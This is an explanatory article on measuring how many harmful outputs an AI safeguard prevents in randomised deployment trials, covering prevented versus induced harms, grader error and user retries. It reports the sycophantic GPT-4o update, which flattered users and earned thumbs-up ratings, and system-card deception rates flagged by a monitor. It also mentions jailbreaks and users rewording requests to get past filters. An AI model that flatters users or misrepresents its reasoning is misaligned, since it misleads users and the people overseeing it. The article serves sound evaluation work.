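# How many harmful outputs did an AI safeguard prevent? Bounds from randomised deployment trials

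## What does a randomised test of an AI safeguard show, and what does it leave unseen?

Safeguards on AI chat systems are meant to prevent harmful outputs. A safeguard may be a filter that screens the model's answers, a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message) or a version of the model with extra safety training. To find out how well a safeguard works on real traffic, a developer can run a randomised deployment trial, in which software randomly sends each incoming conversation to the system with the safeguard or the system without it. A grader (a person or another model) labels the responses harmful or harmless under a stated policy, and the developer compares the two groups, or arms. Online companies test product changes in much the same way and call it A/B testing.

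Suppose such a trial has 100,000 conversations in each arm, and a conversation counts as harmful if it contains a harmful output. The grader finds 120 harmful conversations without the safeguard and 40 with it. The difference, 80, is the right estimate of the net number of harms prevented. But the counts would be the same whether the safeguard prevented 80 harms and caused none, or prevented 120 and caused 40 new ones. Ten times the traffic would not show which happened, because no conversation runs both with and without the safeguard.

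### One conversation, two potential outcomes

Statisticians define two potential outcomes for every conversation. Y(0) is the result it would have without the safeguard, and Y(1) is the result it would have with it. Each equals 1 if the result is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. The safeguard's effect on a single conversation is the difference between the two. Nobody can observe that difference, because each conversation goes to only one arm of the trial and so shows only one of its two outcomes.

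Sending the same request again the next day does not necessarily reveal the potential outcome that was missing the first time. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the example of someone whose headache stays when they take no aspirin, then goes when they take it. The person before and the person after are two separate units, each with one outcome missing, and the headache might have gone anyway. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so a second run can differ from the first even when nothing else has changed.

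Using the notation Y(0) and Y(1) requires two assumptions. The first is no interference, which means that a conversation's outcome does not depend on which arm other conversations were assigned to. This assumption fails if a user blocked by the filter rephrases the request in a new conversation that is assigned to the other arm. The second is that "with the safeguard" refers to the same safeguard throughout the trial, which is no longer true if the developer updates the filter partway through.

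Random assignment makes the arms comparable. In the simplest design, a completely randomised experiment, the developer fixes the size of each arm and every possible split of the conversations is equally likely. *A First Course in Causal Inference* uses a simulation to compare random with selective assignment. The simulated treatment changes patients' outcomes by about −0.5 on average. When a doctor knows how each patient will respond and treats only those the treatment will not harm, treated patients do better than untreated ones by 2.17. Assigning treatment by coin flip gives a difference of −0.55, close to the true effect. A developer who switched on a filter only for suspicious-looking conversations would introduce the opposite bias, because harmful outputs would be concentrated in the filtered arm and make the filter look useless or harmful.

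### Four types of conversation

Two outcomes with two possible values each allow four types of conversation. The letters stand for the number of conversations of each type.

| Type | Y(0), without the safeguard | Y(1), with the safeguard | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful under both conditions | 1 | 1 | B |
| Prevented harm | 1 | 0 | P |
| Induced harm | 0 | 1 | I |
| Harmful under neither | 0 | 0 | C |

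The developer has a different table.

| Arm | Harmful | Harmless | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the safeguard | 120 | 99,880 | 100,000 |
| With the safeguard | 40 | 99,960 | 100,000 |

A safeguard can plausibly induce harms. A system prompt that asks for safety warnings could lead a model to spell out the dangerous step it is warning against. Induced harms can also arise by chance. If the safeguard merely changes which words the model happens to sample, some conversations that would have been harmless will turn out harmful, and others the reverse.

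Every cell of the observed table mixes two types of conversation, as *Model-free causal inference of binary experimental data* (Ding and Miratrix, 2017) explains for trials of this kind. The 120 harmful conversations in the arm without the safeguard include some that would have been harmful even with it and some that it would have made harmless. The 40 in the other arm combine the "harmful under both" type with harms the safeguard induced. The developer cannot tell which of the two types in a cell an individual conversation belongs to.

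Counting equations leads to the same conclusion. Random assignment lets the developer estimate the harm rate without the safeguard, p0, which is the share of all conversations that are type B or P, and the harm rate with the safeguard, p1, which is the share that are type B or I. The four counts must also add up to the total, so there are three equations for four unknowns, which leaves one count free. For example, replacing one "harmful under both" conversation and one "harmful under neither" conversation with one prevented harm and one induced harm leaves both harm rates unchanged.

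### Two populations that fit the same trial

The two populations below differ by forty such swaps. In the one-way population, the safeguard prevents some harms and causes none. In the two-way population, it prevents more harms but also causes some. The figures are per 100,000 conversations.

| | One-way population | Two-way population |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful under both conditions | 40 | 0 |
| Prevented harm | 80 | 120 |
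| Induced harm | 0 | 40 |
| Harmful under neither | 99,880 | 99,840 |
| Total harmful without the safeguard | 120 | 120 |
| Total harmful with the safeguard | 40 | 40 |

*Counting Defiers* (Christy and Kowalski, 2024) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A doctor offers three of six smokers a payment for quitting. Two of those three quit, as does one of the other three. If these rates hold for all six, the payment may have helped two patients quit and deterred none, helped three and deterred one, or helped four and deterred two.

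The gap can be much wider when outcomes are common. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) considers an A/B test in which half the users click under each version of a product. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have led half the users to click and stopped the other half from clicking. Kallus concludes that a change with zero average effect cannot really be called harmless. This seems right, and it also applies to safeguards that do well on average.

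A trial can recover the difference between the two rates but not the number of prevented harms. *A General Framework for Identifying the Joint Potential Outcome Distribution through Support Restrictions* (Koch and Imai, 2026) shows that a trial identifies the average of a quantity over a population exactly when that quantity is the sum of a part that depends only on Y(0) and a part that depends only on Y(1). The effect, Y(0) − Y(1), is such a sum. The marker for a prevented harm is Y(0) × (1 − Y(1)), which equals 1 for prevented harms and 0 for everything else. This product cannot be written as such a sum for all four types.

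The trial does determine the number of prevented harms if we assume that the safeguard induces no harm in any conversation, so that I = 0. This assumption is called monotonicity. For the three remaining types of conversation, Y(0) × (1 − Y(1)) always equals Y(0) − Y(1), so the number of prevented harms equals the net number, and only the one-way population fits the data. This result depends heavily on monotonicity, and the evidence for monotonicity has to come from outside the trial. Ding and Miratrix point out that trial data cannot refute monotonicity as long as the treatment does no harm on average. A drop from 120 to 40 is therefore consistent with monotonicity but does not support it.

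### The outcome correlation

One can express the free number as I, B, or the correlation between Y(0) and Y(1) across conversations. The correlation is high when the conversations that are harmful with the safeguard would also have been harmful without it. This is true of all 40 such conversations in the one-way population, but in the two-way population none of the 40 are among the 120 that would have been harmful without the safeguard.

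Ding and Dasgupta (2015), in *A Potential Tale of Two by Two Tables from Completely Randomized Experiments*, write the covariance of the two potential outcomes in terms of the type counts. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

ρ = (B × C − P × I) / √[(B + P)(I + C)(B + I)(P + C)]

Types B and C, whose two outcomes agree, raise the correlation, and the types whose outcomes differ lower it. The formula gives ρ ≈ 0.58 for the one-way population and ρ ≈ −0.0007 for the two-way population.

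The correlation cannot be 1 when the two harm rates differ, because that would require every conversation to have the same outcome in both conditions. With rates of 120 and 40 per 100,000, the maximum is 0.58, which occurs under monotonicity. In the two-way population, the correlation is close to zero. An analyst who assumes independent outcomes because that seems neutral is in effect assuming that nearly all of the 40 remaining harms are induced, because under independence only about 0.05 conversations per 100,000 would be harmful in both conditions.

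Once the two rates are known, the correlation ρ determines how many harms the safeguard induced and how many it prevented. In the running example, the safeguard induced roughly 40 − 69ρ harms per 100,000 and always prevented 80 more than that. With a correlation of 0.3, it would have induced about 19 and prevented about 99.

### Three meanings of "the effect"

A report that "the safeguard averted 80 harms" could refer to several quantities, and they differ in how much they need the correlation.

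The net number of harms averted, A, covers only the conversations that received the safeguard. It is the number of those that would have been harmful without the safeguard, minus the number that were harmful. Ding and Miratrix, who credit the statistician Paul Rosenbaum with proposing this "attributable effect" in 2001, show that inference about A does not depend on the correlation. The estimate of A here is 120 − 40 = 80.

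The average effect, p0 − p1, covers all 200,000 conversations, including those in the arm without the safeguard. Its estimate is 0.0008, or 80 per 100,000. The correlation does not affect this estimate but slightly changes the width of the interval around it. The estimate matches that of A because the arms are of equal size and both estimates use the same counts, but the quantities differ. If the developer could rerun the random assignment on the same conversations, the average effect would stay the same, while A would change with the mix of conversations assigned to the safeguarded arm.

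The separate counts P and I depend heavily on the correlation, as the one-way and two-way populations illustrate. Someone who cares only about the total volume of harm does not need these counts, but they matter for asking whether the safeguard has exposed particular users to outputs they would not otherwise have received.

### Where the probability comes from

An interval or a significance test needs a source of randomness. Randomisation inference, founded by Jerzy Neyman and Ronald Fisher, treats all the potential outcomes as fixed, though mostly unknown, so the random assignment is the only source of randomness.

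Neyman's 1923 doctoral work contained the first explicit notation for potential outcomes in randomised experiments, according to *Comments on the Neyman-Fisher Controversy and Its Consequences* (2014). The relevant part, on crop trials, is available in English as Splawa-Neyman (1990), *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*. Neyman imagined one urn for each crop variety, holding one ball for each plot of land, with the plot's potential yield written on the ball. Drawing a plot's ball from one urn removes that plot's balls from all the others. The uncertainty of the difference between two varieties depends partly on r, the correlation between their yields on the same plot, and Neyman saw no direct way to calculate r from the data. He advised taking r = 1, which is reasonable if both varieties react alike to the soil. In the running example, no population with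 the given harm rates could have a correlation of 1.

Fisher's *The Design of Experiments* (1935) called randomisation a "reasoned basis" for inference and tested the hypothesis that the treatment changes nothing for any unit. Under that hypothesis, each unit's unobserved outcome is the same as its observed one. In the running example, this means that the 160 harmful conversations would have been harmful in either arm, and that 120 fell in one arm and 40 in the other by chance. A split at least that lopsided would occur in fewer than one in a billion random assignments, which is strong evidence that the safeguard changed the outcome of at least some conversations. Neyman tested a weaker hypothesis, that the average effect is zero. A safeguard that prevents 60 harmful conversations and causes 60 others satisfies Neyman's hypothesis but violates Fisher's.

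The main alternative is to treat the conversations in the trial as a random sample from a much larger, perhaps infinite, population. *Bridging Finite and Super Population Causal Inference* (Ding, Li and Miratrix, 2017) compares the two views. The difference between the arms varies less in the fixed-population view, because chance affects only which arm each conversation is assigned to, not which conversations enter the trial. The two variances differ by the variance of the individual effects divided by the number of conversations. The variance of the individual effects cannot be calculated from the data, because it depends on both outcomes of the same conversation. Analysts therefore often use the same variance estimate under both views, which makes it somewhat too large for the fixed population.

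Which view is better depends on the question. The fixed population is enough for a developer who wants to account for what happened to the 200,000 conversations in the trial. Predicting next month's traffic requires assuming that it resembles the trial, which random assignment does not guarantee. Even for the fixed population, randomisation makes a badly unbalanced split unlikely but not impossible. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) states that once the assignment has taken place, the fact that it was random does not rule out any values of the unseen outcomes.

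Monotonicity also means different things in the two views. Chen, Roth and Spiess (2025), in *Testing Monotonicity in a Finite Population*, define it as no two units having effects of opposite sign, which is equivalent to I = 0 for a safeguard that helps on average. In the fixed-population view, this is a claim about the conversations in the trial. In the sampling view, it is a claim about every conversation that could have entered the trial, so the trial might contain no induced harms even though the wider traffic does. Any observed counts are compatible with monotonicity in the sampling view. For a fixed population, Chen and colleagues prove that different type counts produce different distributions of the observed counts over repeated assignments, but a developer can assign the traffic only once.

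## How are safeguards tested on live traffic, and what can distort the counts?

In the running example, software splits the traffic into two groups, and a grader labels 120 conversations as harmful in one group and 40 in the other. Errors in the split or the labels can distort these counts, and collecting more traffic doesn't correct them. A developer has to get both counts right before addressing the missing outcome correlation.

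### Four ways to compare

A plain A/B test is randomised because chance alone decides who gets the safeguard. The developer fixes the outcome and the grading policy in advance and chooses whether to assign messages, conversations or users. Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation*, a guide by the team behind the company's own A/B tests, describes the usual way to assign them. Software combines each unit's identifier with a fixed seed and applies a hash function, which produces a random-looking number. That number determines the unit's arm, with or without the safeguard, and the same identifier always gets the same arm. Both systems serve traffic over the same days, and a grader labels the responses without knowing which arm they came from.

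Software faults can distort the counts even when conversations are assigned at random. At Microsoft News, a configuration error removed the search box from both arms of a test, so comparing the arms showed nothing wrong. Microsoft found the fault only by looking at a third group, the "standard control", whose members ran none of the experiment's code. Comparing the arms of a safeguard trial would miss a similar fault if the trial's own software switched off an existing filter in both. The safeguarded arm can also lose records if a filter blocks requests before they are logged, which makes the arm look smaller than it should. Coin-flip assignment of 200,000 conversations should put between about 99,550 and 100,450 in each arm, so an arm with 98,000 logged conversations has probably lost some.

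A staged rollout gives the safeguard to a small share of traffic and then raises the share, as in Microsoft's example of 1%, then 5%, then 10%. The design is randomised if software picks each stage's share at random and the remaining traffic serves as a control over the same days. Releasing first to staff, then to beta testers and then to everyone is not randomised, because staff and beta testers differ from the public. Early stages also include too few conversations to measure rare harms well. One per cent of 200,000 conversations is 2,000. At the rates in the running example, the developer should expect about one harmful conversation in 2,000 with the safeguard and two or three in 2,000 without it.

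Adding up counts across the stages of a rollout can make a safeguard look effective when it isn't. Suppose a safeguard does nothing. In week one, 1% of a million conversations get it, and the harm rate is 200 per 100,000 in both groups. In week two, half of another million conversations get it, and the harm rate in both groups has dropped to 100 per 100,000 for unrelated reasons. The pooled rates are 166 per 100,000 without the safeguard and 102 with it. The safeguard appears to cut harm by 39% because most of the conversations that got it were in week two, when the harm rate was lower. Comparing the groups within each week removes the error.

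A holdout group is the reverse of an early stage. After launch, the developer keeps a few per cent of users, chosen at random, on the system without the safeguard. The developer can then measure whether the safeguard still works months later, once people who want harmful outputs have had time to learn how to get around it. But this means knowingly withholding a safeguard that the developer already believes works, which is hard to defend when the harms are serious.

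The before-and-after design compares the harm rate in the weeks before launch with the rate in the weeks after. It involves no random assignment, so the safeguard's effect can be confused with that of anything else that changes the counts in the same week, such as a news event, a school holiday or a newly circulating jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety rules). The design is easy to run, and a large, sudden change can still be convincing.

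Developers can make any of the randomised designs more precise if the safeguard acts only on some conversations. When Microsoft's search engine Bing tested a new weather answer, most users in the test never asked about the weather, and the noise from their data hid the effect. Microsoft therefore recommends counterfactual logging, in which the control system records, for each request, whether the new feature would have appeared. A developer can run a filter silently in the arm without the safeguard and log what it would have blocked. In the one-way population from the previous section, this narrows the comparison from 120 against 40 to 80 against 0, and the standard error of the difference falls from about 13 to about 9. The method does not work for a system prompt or a new model version, which can alter every response.

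### The GPT-4o update: a randomised test of the wrong outcome

The best-documented case of live testing going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how the update got through testing.

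Before launch, the company ran its standard evaluations, had experienced staff chat with the model, and then ran an A/B test on a small number of users. The A/B test tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between responses shown side by side, and usage patterns. Users seemed to like the new version. Some of the staff who tested it thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy. The company launched it on the basis of the good results, despite the testers' doubts. It later called this "the wrong call" and said that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals".

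The problem was the outcome measure, since nothing in this account suggests a fault in the random assignment. People tend to give flattery a thumbs-up, so the measure probably counted the harm as a benefit. The update had also added users' thumbs ratings to the model's training signals, so the test partly measured how well the model had learned to earn those ratings. Testing on ten times as many users would not have removed this bias and would only have made the case for launch look stronger.

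OpenAI has since promised to block launches based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good, and it has added sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. In a safeguard trial, the grader must label the harm in question, because user satisfaction is no substitute for measuring it. In OpenAI's internal testing of "safety summaries", a ChatGPT safeguard for risks that become clear only over time, users had no meaningful preference between everyday responses with and without the summaries. That result is useful for assessing side effects, but it does not show how many harmful responses the summaries prevented.

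### Harm rates from production

Randomised trials with published counts of harmful outputs in each arm seem to be rare. Developers publish safety figures with some connection to real traffic, but most come from other study designs.

The closest example is in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three months after the GPT-4o account. This time the company measured sycophancy directly in early A/B tests, by grading a random sample of responses. Compared with the latest GPT-4o, the new model's responses were sycophantic 69% less often for free users and 75% less often for paying users. On a fixed set of test conversations, the average sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 to 0.052, so the live and offline results roughly agree.

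The card does not give the number of responses sampled or the number of sycophantic ones in each arm, so the percentages are hard to interpret. A fall of about 70% could be from 1,000 to 300, which chance could not plausibly produce, or from 10 to 3. With equal samples and no real effect, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 3 would occur about 9% of the time. The trial also compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, which differ in far more than GPT-5's training against sycophancy, so the result is weak evidence of what that training did on its own.

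The same card also compares rates of deception, meaning responses that misrepresent the model's reasoning or actions. OpenAI ran a monitor over a large set of conversations representative of production traffic. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of responses from the older model, o3, and about 2.1% of those from a near-final version of GPT-5's reasoning model. OpenAI does not present this as a randomised trial, but it reports the monitor's error rates, which few such figures include. In a test set, 81% of the responses the monitor flagged were deceptive, and it caught 84% of the deceptive ones.

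OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates harm rates for a later model before its release. The company took recent conversations with the previous model, had GPT-5.5 write a new final response to each, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns, or 56 per 100,000, would be flagged as potentially violating its harassment policy. This is the same order of magnitude as the running example. The estimate does not account for filters and other safeguards outside the model, so OpenAI expects lower rates in production. It also warns of sometimes significant biases, which it found by regenerating the previous model's responses and comparing their rates with those in the real traffic. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used a method called Deployment Simulation to forecast changes in disallowed content.

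Some of the harms that matter most are much rarer still. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial with 100,000 messages per arm would contain about ten such messages in each arm, and a harmful reply to only some of them. OpenAI also estimated that, after an update to ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025, responses falling short of its standards in difficult mental health conversations had become 65% less common in recent production traffic. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) gives a range of 65% to 80% for the update's work on distress more broadly. How far to trust a percentage fall like this depends on whether it comes from a randomised comparison or a before-and-after one.

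Other figures come from deliberately difficult prompts. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests taken from production and from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful responses. Such comparisons can rank two models, but a developer cannot use them to estimate how many harmful outputs to expect per 100,000 ordinary conversations.

### Field experiments, benchmarks and simulations

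Academic researchers rarely control a large chat service, so their live studies tend to measure something other than a safeguard's effect on a chatbot's harmful outputs. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment in seven Reddit communities with 893 people who had recently posted toxic comments. They assigned each person to a control group or to a conversation with one of five chatbots designed to encourage better behaviour. Many participants engaged in good faith, and some expressed remorse, but their toxic behaviour over the following month did not differ significantly from the control group's. The experiment shows that assignment by user is practical on a live platform, but the harmful outputs were people's comments and the chatbot was the treatment. In *SAFETY NUDGES*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) had 45 frequent chatbot users spend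 two weeks trying a browser tool that flags worrying responses. Nearly all reported greater awareness of AI's potential harms, but there was no clear change in behaviour.

Larger effects come from benchmarks. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, put a filter in front of a small language model and tested it on 970 prompts. The model answered 527 of the 720 prompts labelled harmful without the filter and 17 with it, a 97% fall. Refusals of the 250 safe prompts rose from 3 to 27. About three-quarters of the prompts in this benchmark are harmful, and a filter may do much better or worse on the messier harmful requests in real traffic. The test also could not have detected induced harm, because the researchers generated one response per prompt and worked out afterwards which responses each version of the filter would have blocked. The filter could therefore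 only remove answers, so monotonicity held by construction.

In *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model played teenagers aged 13 to 17 in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, and another model graded the replies against 22 criteria. The overall failure rate was 43.3% with the default system prompt and 24.9% with one that gave the user's age and asked for extra care. Failures that involved emotional dependence dropped from 54% to 15%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. The simulation can show where a system prompt helps, but not how often these situations arise among real teenagers.

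### What a small grader error does to the counts

A grader can miss harmful outputs and flag harmless ones. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless outputs it passes. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.9995 misses one harmful output in ten and wrongly flags one harmless output in 2,000.

| Per 100,000 conversations | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
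|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 120 | 40 |
| Harmful and flagged | 108 | 36 |
| Harmless but flagged | 50 | 50 |
| Total flagged | 158 | 86 |

The safeguard actually cuts harm by a factor of 3, but the labels give a factor of only 1.8. Almost all conversations are harmless, so even a tiny false positive rate adds about 50 false alarms to each arm. The difference between the arms is much less distorted. It falls from 80 to 72, because the false alarms nearly cancel and only the missed harms remain. False positives therefore distort a reported percentage reduction much more than a reported net number of harms averted.

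If the developer knows both error rates, it can calculate the true counts with simple algebra. But specificity this high is hard to measure precisely. Hand-checking 10,000 harmless conversations would turn up about five false positives, which is compatible with a false-positive rate anywhere from about 16 to 117 per 100,000. At the upper end, false positives could account for all 86 flags in the safeguarded arm.

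Having people review every flagged conversation works better, and in this example they would read 244 conversations instead of 200,000. If the reviewers make no mistakes, the counts become 108 and 36, which again differ by a factor of 3. The reviewers still don't see the 16 harmful conversations that the grader missed.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. When OpenAI checked its factual-error grader for GPT-5 against human judgements, the two agreed on 75% of claims. Where they disagreed, the grader tended to catch errors that the humans had missed. A poorly chosen outcome can distort the counts as much as a poor grader can. Cognetti and Krishnamachari counted a harmful prompt as answered if the model did not refuse it. One of them read a random sample of 40 such answers and found that 6 were safe.

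All this assumes that the grader is equally accurate in both arms, which a safeguard may change. A system prompt that adds warnings and a careful tone could make harmful content harder to spot. If the grader's sensitivity fell from 0.9 to 0.6 in the safeguarded arm, it would flag 24 of the 40 harmful conversations there instead of 36, and the 12 additional misses would be wrongly counted as harms prevented. Hiding the arm from the grader does not solve this, because the responses themselves differ.

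### False alarms that look like induced harms

Grader error distorts the counts more when a developer tries to count prevented and induced harms directly by comparing both systems' responses to the same prompt. In the one-way population, the safeguard induces no harm. Suppose the grader from the example above labels both responses to each of 100,000 prompts in this population, with independent errors.

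| Type | True count | Count from the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful under both conditions | 40 | 32 |
| Prevented harm | 80 | 125 |
| Induced harm | 0 | 54 |
| Harmful under neither | 99,880 | 99,789 |

The labels show 54 induced harms where there are none. About 50 of these are prompts where both responses were harmless but the grader wrongly flagged only the one from the safeguarded system. Most of the others are prompts where both responses were harmful but the grader missed the one from the system without the safeguard. Errors in the opposite direction inflate the count of prevented harms by nearly as much. The result closely resembles the two-way population, which has 120 prevented and 40 induced harms, although it came from the one-way population. If the same prompts tend to fool the grader both times, its errors are not independent and there will be fewer of these false cases, by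 an amount that has to be measured.

One remedy is to measure how often labels change when the system stays the same. *SafeStart* (2026) benchmarks a method that makes some language models cheaper to run by using fewer of their internal components. The study reruns the same prompts in a different order and uses the number of safety labels that flip as a "noise floor". It attributes extra flips to the cheaper setting only if that setting changes more labels than the first rerun did. Without such a baseline, a table of label changes overstates the harm a safeguard has caused.

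### How many wrong labels would overturn the result?

The corrections above need estimates of the grader's error rates. Heng and Shaw (2022), in *A Model-Free and Finite-Population-Exact Framework for Randomized Experiments*, work out without such estimates how many labels would have to be wrong for the trial's conclusion to change. Their method uses randomisation inference, makes no assumption about how the errors arise, and works for both Fisher's and Neyman's null hypotheses.

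The method finds the smallest number of recorded labels that would have to be wrong for the true labels to reverse the verdict of a significance test. The share of labels that would still be correct is the "warning accuracy". If the grader's actual accuracy is higher than this, labelling errors can't have reversed the verdict, but otherwise they might have. A lower warning accuracy therefore means that the verdict can withstand more labelling errors.

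A small p-value does not guarantee a low warning accuracy. Heng and Shaw give the example of one treated person and 1,000 untreated people, where only the treated person has the outcome. The p-value is 1/1,001, but a single wrong label would erase the finding.

Their main application is a trial of finasteride, a drug for preventing prostate cancer. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 803 of 4,368 men on the drug and in 1,147 of 4,692 on a placebo. But the drug also seemed to increase high-grade cancers, with 280 cases against 237 on the placebo. Both results were statistically significant. It would take at least 147 wrong diagnoses to overturn the first result, a warning accuracy of 98.37%, but only 11 to overturn the second, a warning accuracy of 99.88%.

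The kind of error matters as well as the number. In the worst case for the second result, 9 of the 11 errors are high-grade cancers that doctors missed in the placebo group. Such misses are plausible because finasteride shrinks the prostate, which makes a biopsy more likely to find a cancer that is there. Heng and Shaw conclude that the preventive effect is the more reliable finding, and that the apparent increase in high-grade cancers is more likely an artefact of better detection. A safeguard that changes how visible harmful content is to the grader can distort the counts in the same way.

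The same calculation applies to the 158 and 86 flagged conversations above. At least 40 of the 200,000 labels would have to be wrong to overturn the result of a two-sided test of Fisher's hypothesis at the 5% level, so the warning accuracy is 99.98%. The grader in the example makes about 116 errors, so its accuracy is 99.94%. This is below the warning accuracy, so the grader's accuracy alone cannot guarantee the conclusion.

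The worst case is far-fetched here, though, because at least 32 of the 40 errors would have to be missed harms in the safeguarded arm, where this grader should miss about four. The conclusion that the safeguard changed some outcomes is probably sound unless the safeguard makes harmful content much harder to detect. When harms are rare, the number of errors is more informative than the percentage, because a grader that labelled every conversation harmless would still be 99.92% accurate here.

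### Users who try again

Interference between the arms can distort the counts even when every label is correct. Suppose a filter refuses a request and the user rewords it in a new conversation. If the developer randomly assigns each conversation to an arm, the new one has an even chance of going to the arm without the filter. A harmful response there adds to that arm's count, even though the refusal in the other arm prompted the second attempt.

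The bias can be substantial. In the one-way population, the safeguard blocks 80 of the 120 harmful conversations in every 100,000. Suppose half of the 80 blocked users try once more, and that retries, like first attempts, get past the safeguard one time in three.

| Per 100,000 first attempts | Harmful without the safeguard | Harmful with the safeguard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retries | 120 | 40 | 80 |
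| Retries, assignment by conversation | 140 | 47 | 93 |
| Retries, assignment by user | 120 | 53 | 67 |

If everyone had the safeguard, all 40 retries would meet it and about 13 would succeed, so its real benefit is 67. Assignment by user gives the right answer because a user's second attempt meets the same system as the first. Assignment by conversation sends 20 of the retries to the unprotected system, where they all succeed, so the measured benefit is 93. In this example, retries reduce the safeguard's real benefit but increase the benefit measured under assignment by conversation.

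Persistence seems to change how chatbots respond, though how often people retry in practice has to be measured. Mock and colleagues copied simulated conversations between a teenager and a chatbot at the point where the chatbot had set a limit, then continued the copies with different replies from the teenager. When the teenager pushed back, failures to keep within safe limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points for more than 80% of the chatbots when they ran without the special system prompt.

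Assigning individual messages to the two systems is even worse. Each message comes with the conversation so far, which would include responses from both systems, so after the first message neither arm would show what its own system does by itself.

Even when a trial assigns by user, the same person can end up in both arms. Microsoft warns that people who clear their cookies can land in the other arm on their next visit. Someone determined to get a harmful answer can open a second account, which may be assigned to the other arm, and such people are probably responsible for a disproportionate share of the harmful outputs. Assigning by verified account or payment method would reduce the problem. For business customers, a developer may have to assign whole organisations, because colleagues share results or an administrator insists on one version for everyone.

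The arms can also affect each other through shared components. Microsoft gives the example of two arms that share parts of a machine-learning model. If those parts learn from what users do in the treated arm, the control arm changes too. A developer who retrains both systems on the trial's conversations would distort the comparison in the same way.

The choice of unit also changes what the trial counts. If the unit is a user, the developer might record a harmful outcome for anyone who has at least one conversation containing a harmful output. Under that rule, if the filter stops someone on Monday but they get the same content on Tuesday, the trial does not count a prevented harm. Developers should often want to count harms this way.

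### The price of assigning by user

When a trial assigns users rather than individual messages, all of a user's messages go to the same arm. If some users send many harmful requests and most send none, a few of those heavy senders landing in one arm by chance can shift its count a lot. Treating the messages as independent then makes the result look more precise than it is.

For users who each send m messages, the correction is to multiply the variance by

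1 + (m − 1)r

where r is the correlation between the outcomes of two messages from the same user under the same system. (This is a different quantity from the outcome correlation ρ.) The formula comes from the variance of a sum. If one message has variance v, then m messages contribute m × v on their own, plus r × v for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing the total by m × v gives the factor.

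With five messages per user and a within-user correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, so a million messages give about as much information as 556,000 independent ones. If the 200,000 conversations in the running example came from 40,000 users with five conversations each, the same factor would widen the 95% interval for the difference of 80 from about 55–105 to about 47–113, ignoring the small effect of the outcome correlation on standard errors.

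Real users send different numbers of messages, which increases the variance further. To account for this, m in the formula becomes the sum of users' squared message counts divided by the total number of messages. Suppose nine users in ten send one message each and the tenth sends 41. The average is still five, but the variance factor is about 7.6. A developer who plans a trial around the average user would badly underestimate how many users the trial needs.

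Assigning by conversation avoids most of this loss of precision, because a heavy user's conversations are spread over both arms and roughly balance out. But it leaves the bias from retries, which more traffic can't remove. A larger trial can make up for the precision lost when assigning by user, so assignment by user is usually the better choice for a safeguard that refuses requests.

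## Can the net number of harms averted be bounded without the correlation?

The net number of harms averted, A, can be bounded without knowing the outcome correlation. In the running example, the safeguard averted a net total of about 80 harmful conversations in the arm that received it, with a 95% interval of 51 to 113. The derivation starts from Fisher's test of the hypothesis that the safeguard changed nothing and turns it into a range of plausible values for A.

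### Fisher's exact test

Under Fisher's hypothesis, all 160 harmful conversations would have been harmful in either arm, so assigning the traffic is like drawing balls from an urn. The urn holds 200,000 balls, 160 of them red, and the developer draws 100,000 without putting any back. The number of red balls in the draw follows the hypergeometric distribution:

P(h red) = (160 choose h) × (199,840 choose 100,000 − h) / (200,000 choose 100,000)

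"n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k items out of n. The average draw contains 80 red balls. Harmful conversations are so rare that each one is assigned to an arm almost as if by a separate coin toss, so the standard deviation of the number in each arm is about half the square root of 160, or 6.3. The safeguarded arm had 40 harmful conversations, which is 6.3 standard deviations below the expected 80.

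Fisher's exact test computes its p-value from this distribution by adding up the probabilities of all splits that are no more likely than the observed one. This involves no approximation, but the p-value does not measure how many harms were averted.

### Testing every possible number of averted harms

The net number of harms averted is Rosenbaum's attributable effect, A, with its sign reversed, because a safeguard is meant to avert events. *Attributing Effects to Treatment in Matched Observational Studies* (Rosenbaum, 2002) defines A as the number of treated people who experienced an event that the treatment caused.

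A developer can test any proposed value of A, even though nobody can observe A. The developer assumes that value, works out how many harmful conversations the safeguarded arm would have had without the safeguard, and applies Fisher's test to the adjusted counts. If the assumed value is right, the adjusted arms differ only by chance. The values the test does not reject form the interval. Statisticians call this procedure inverting a test.

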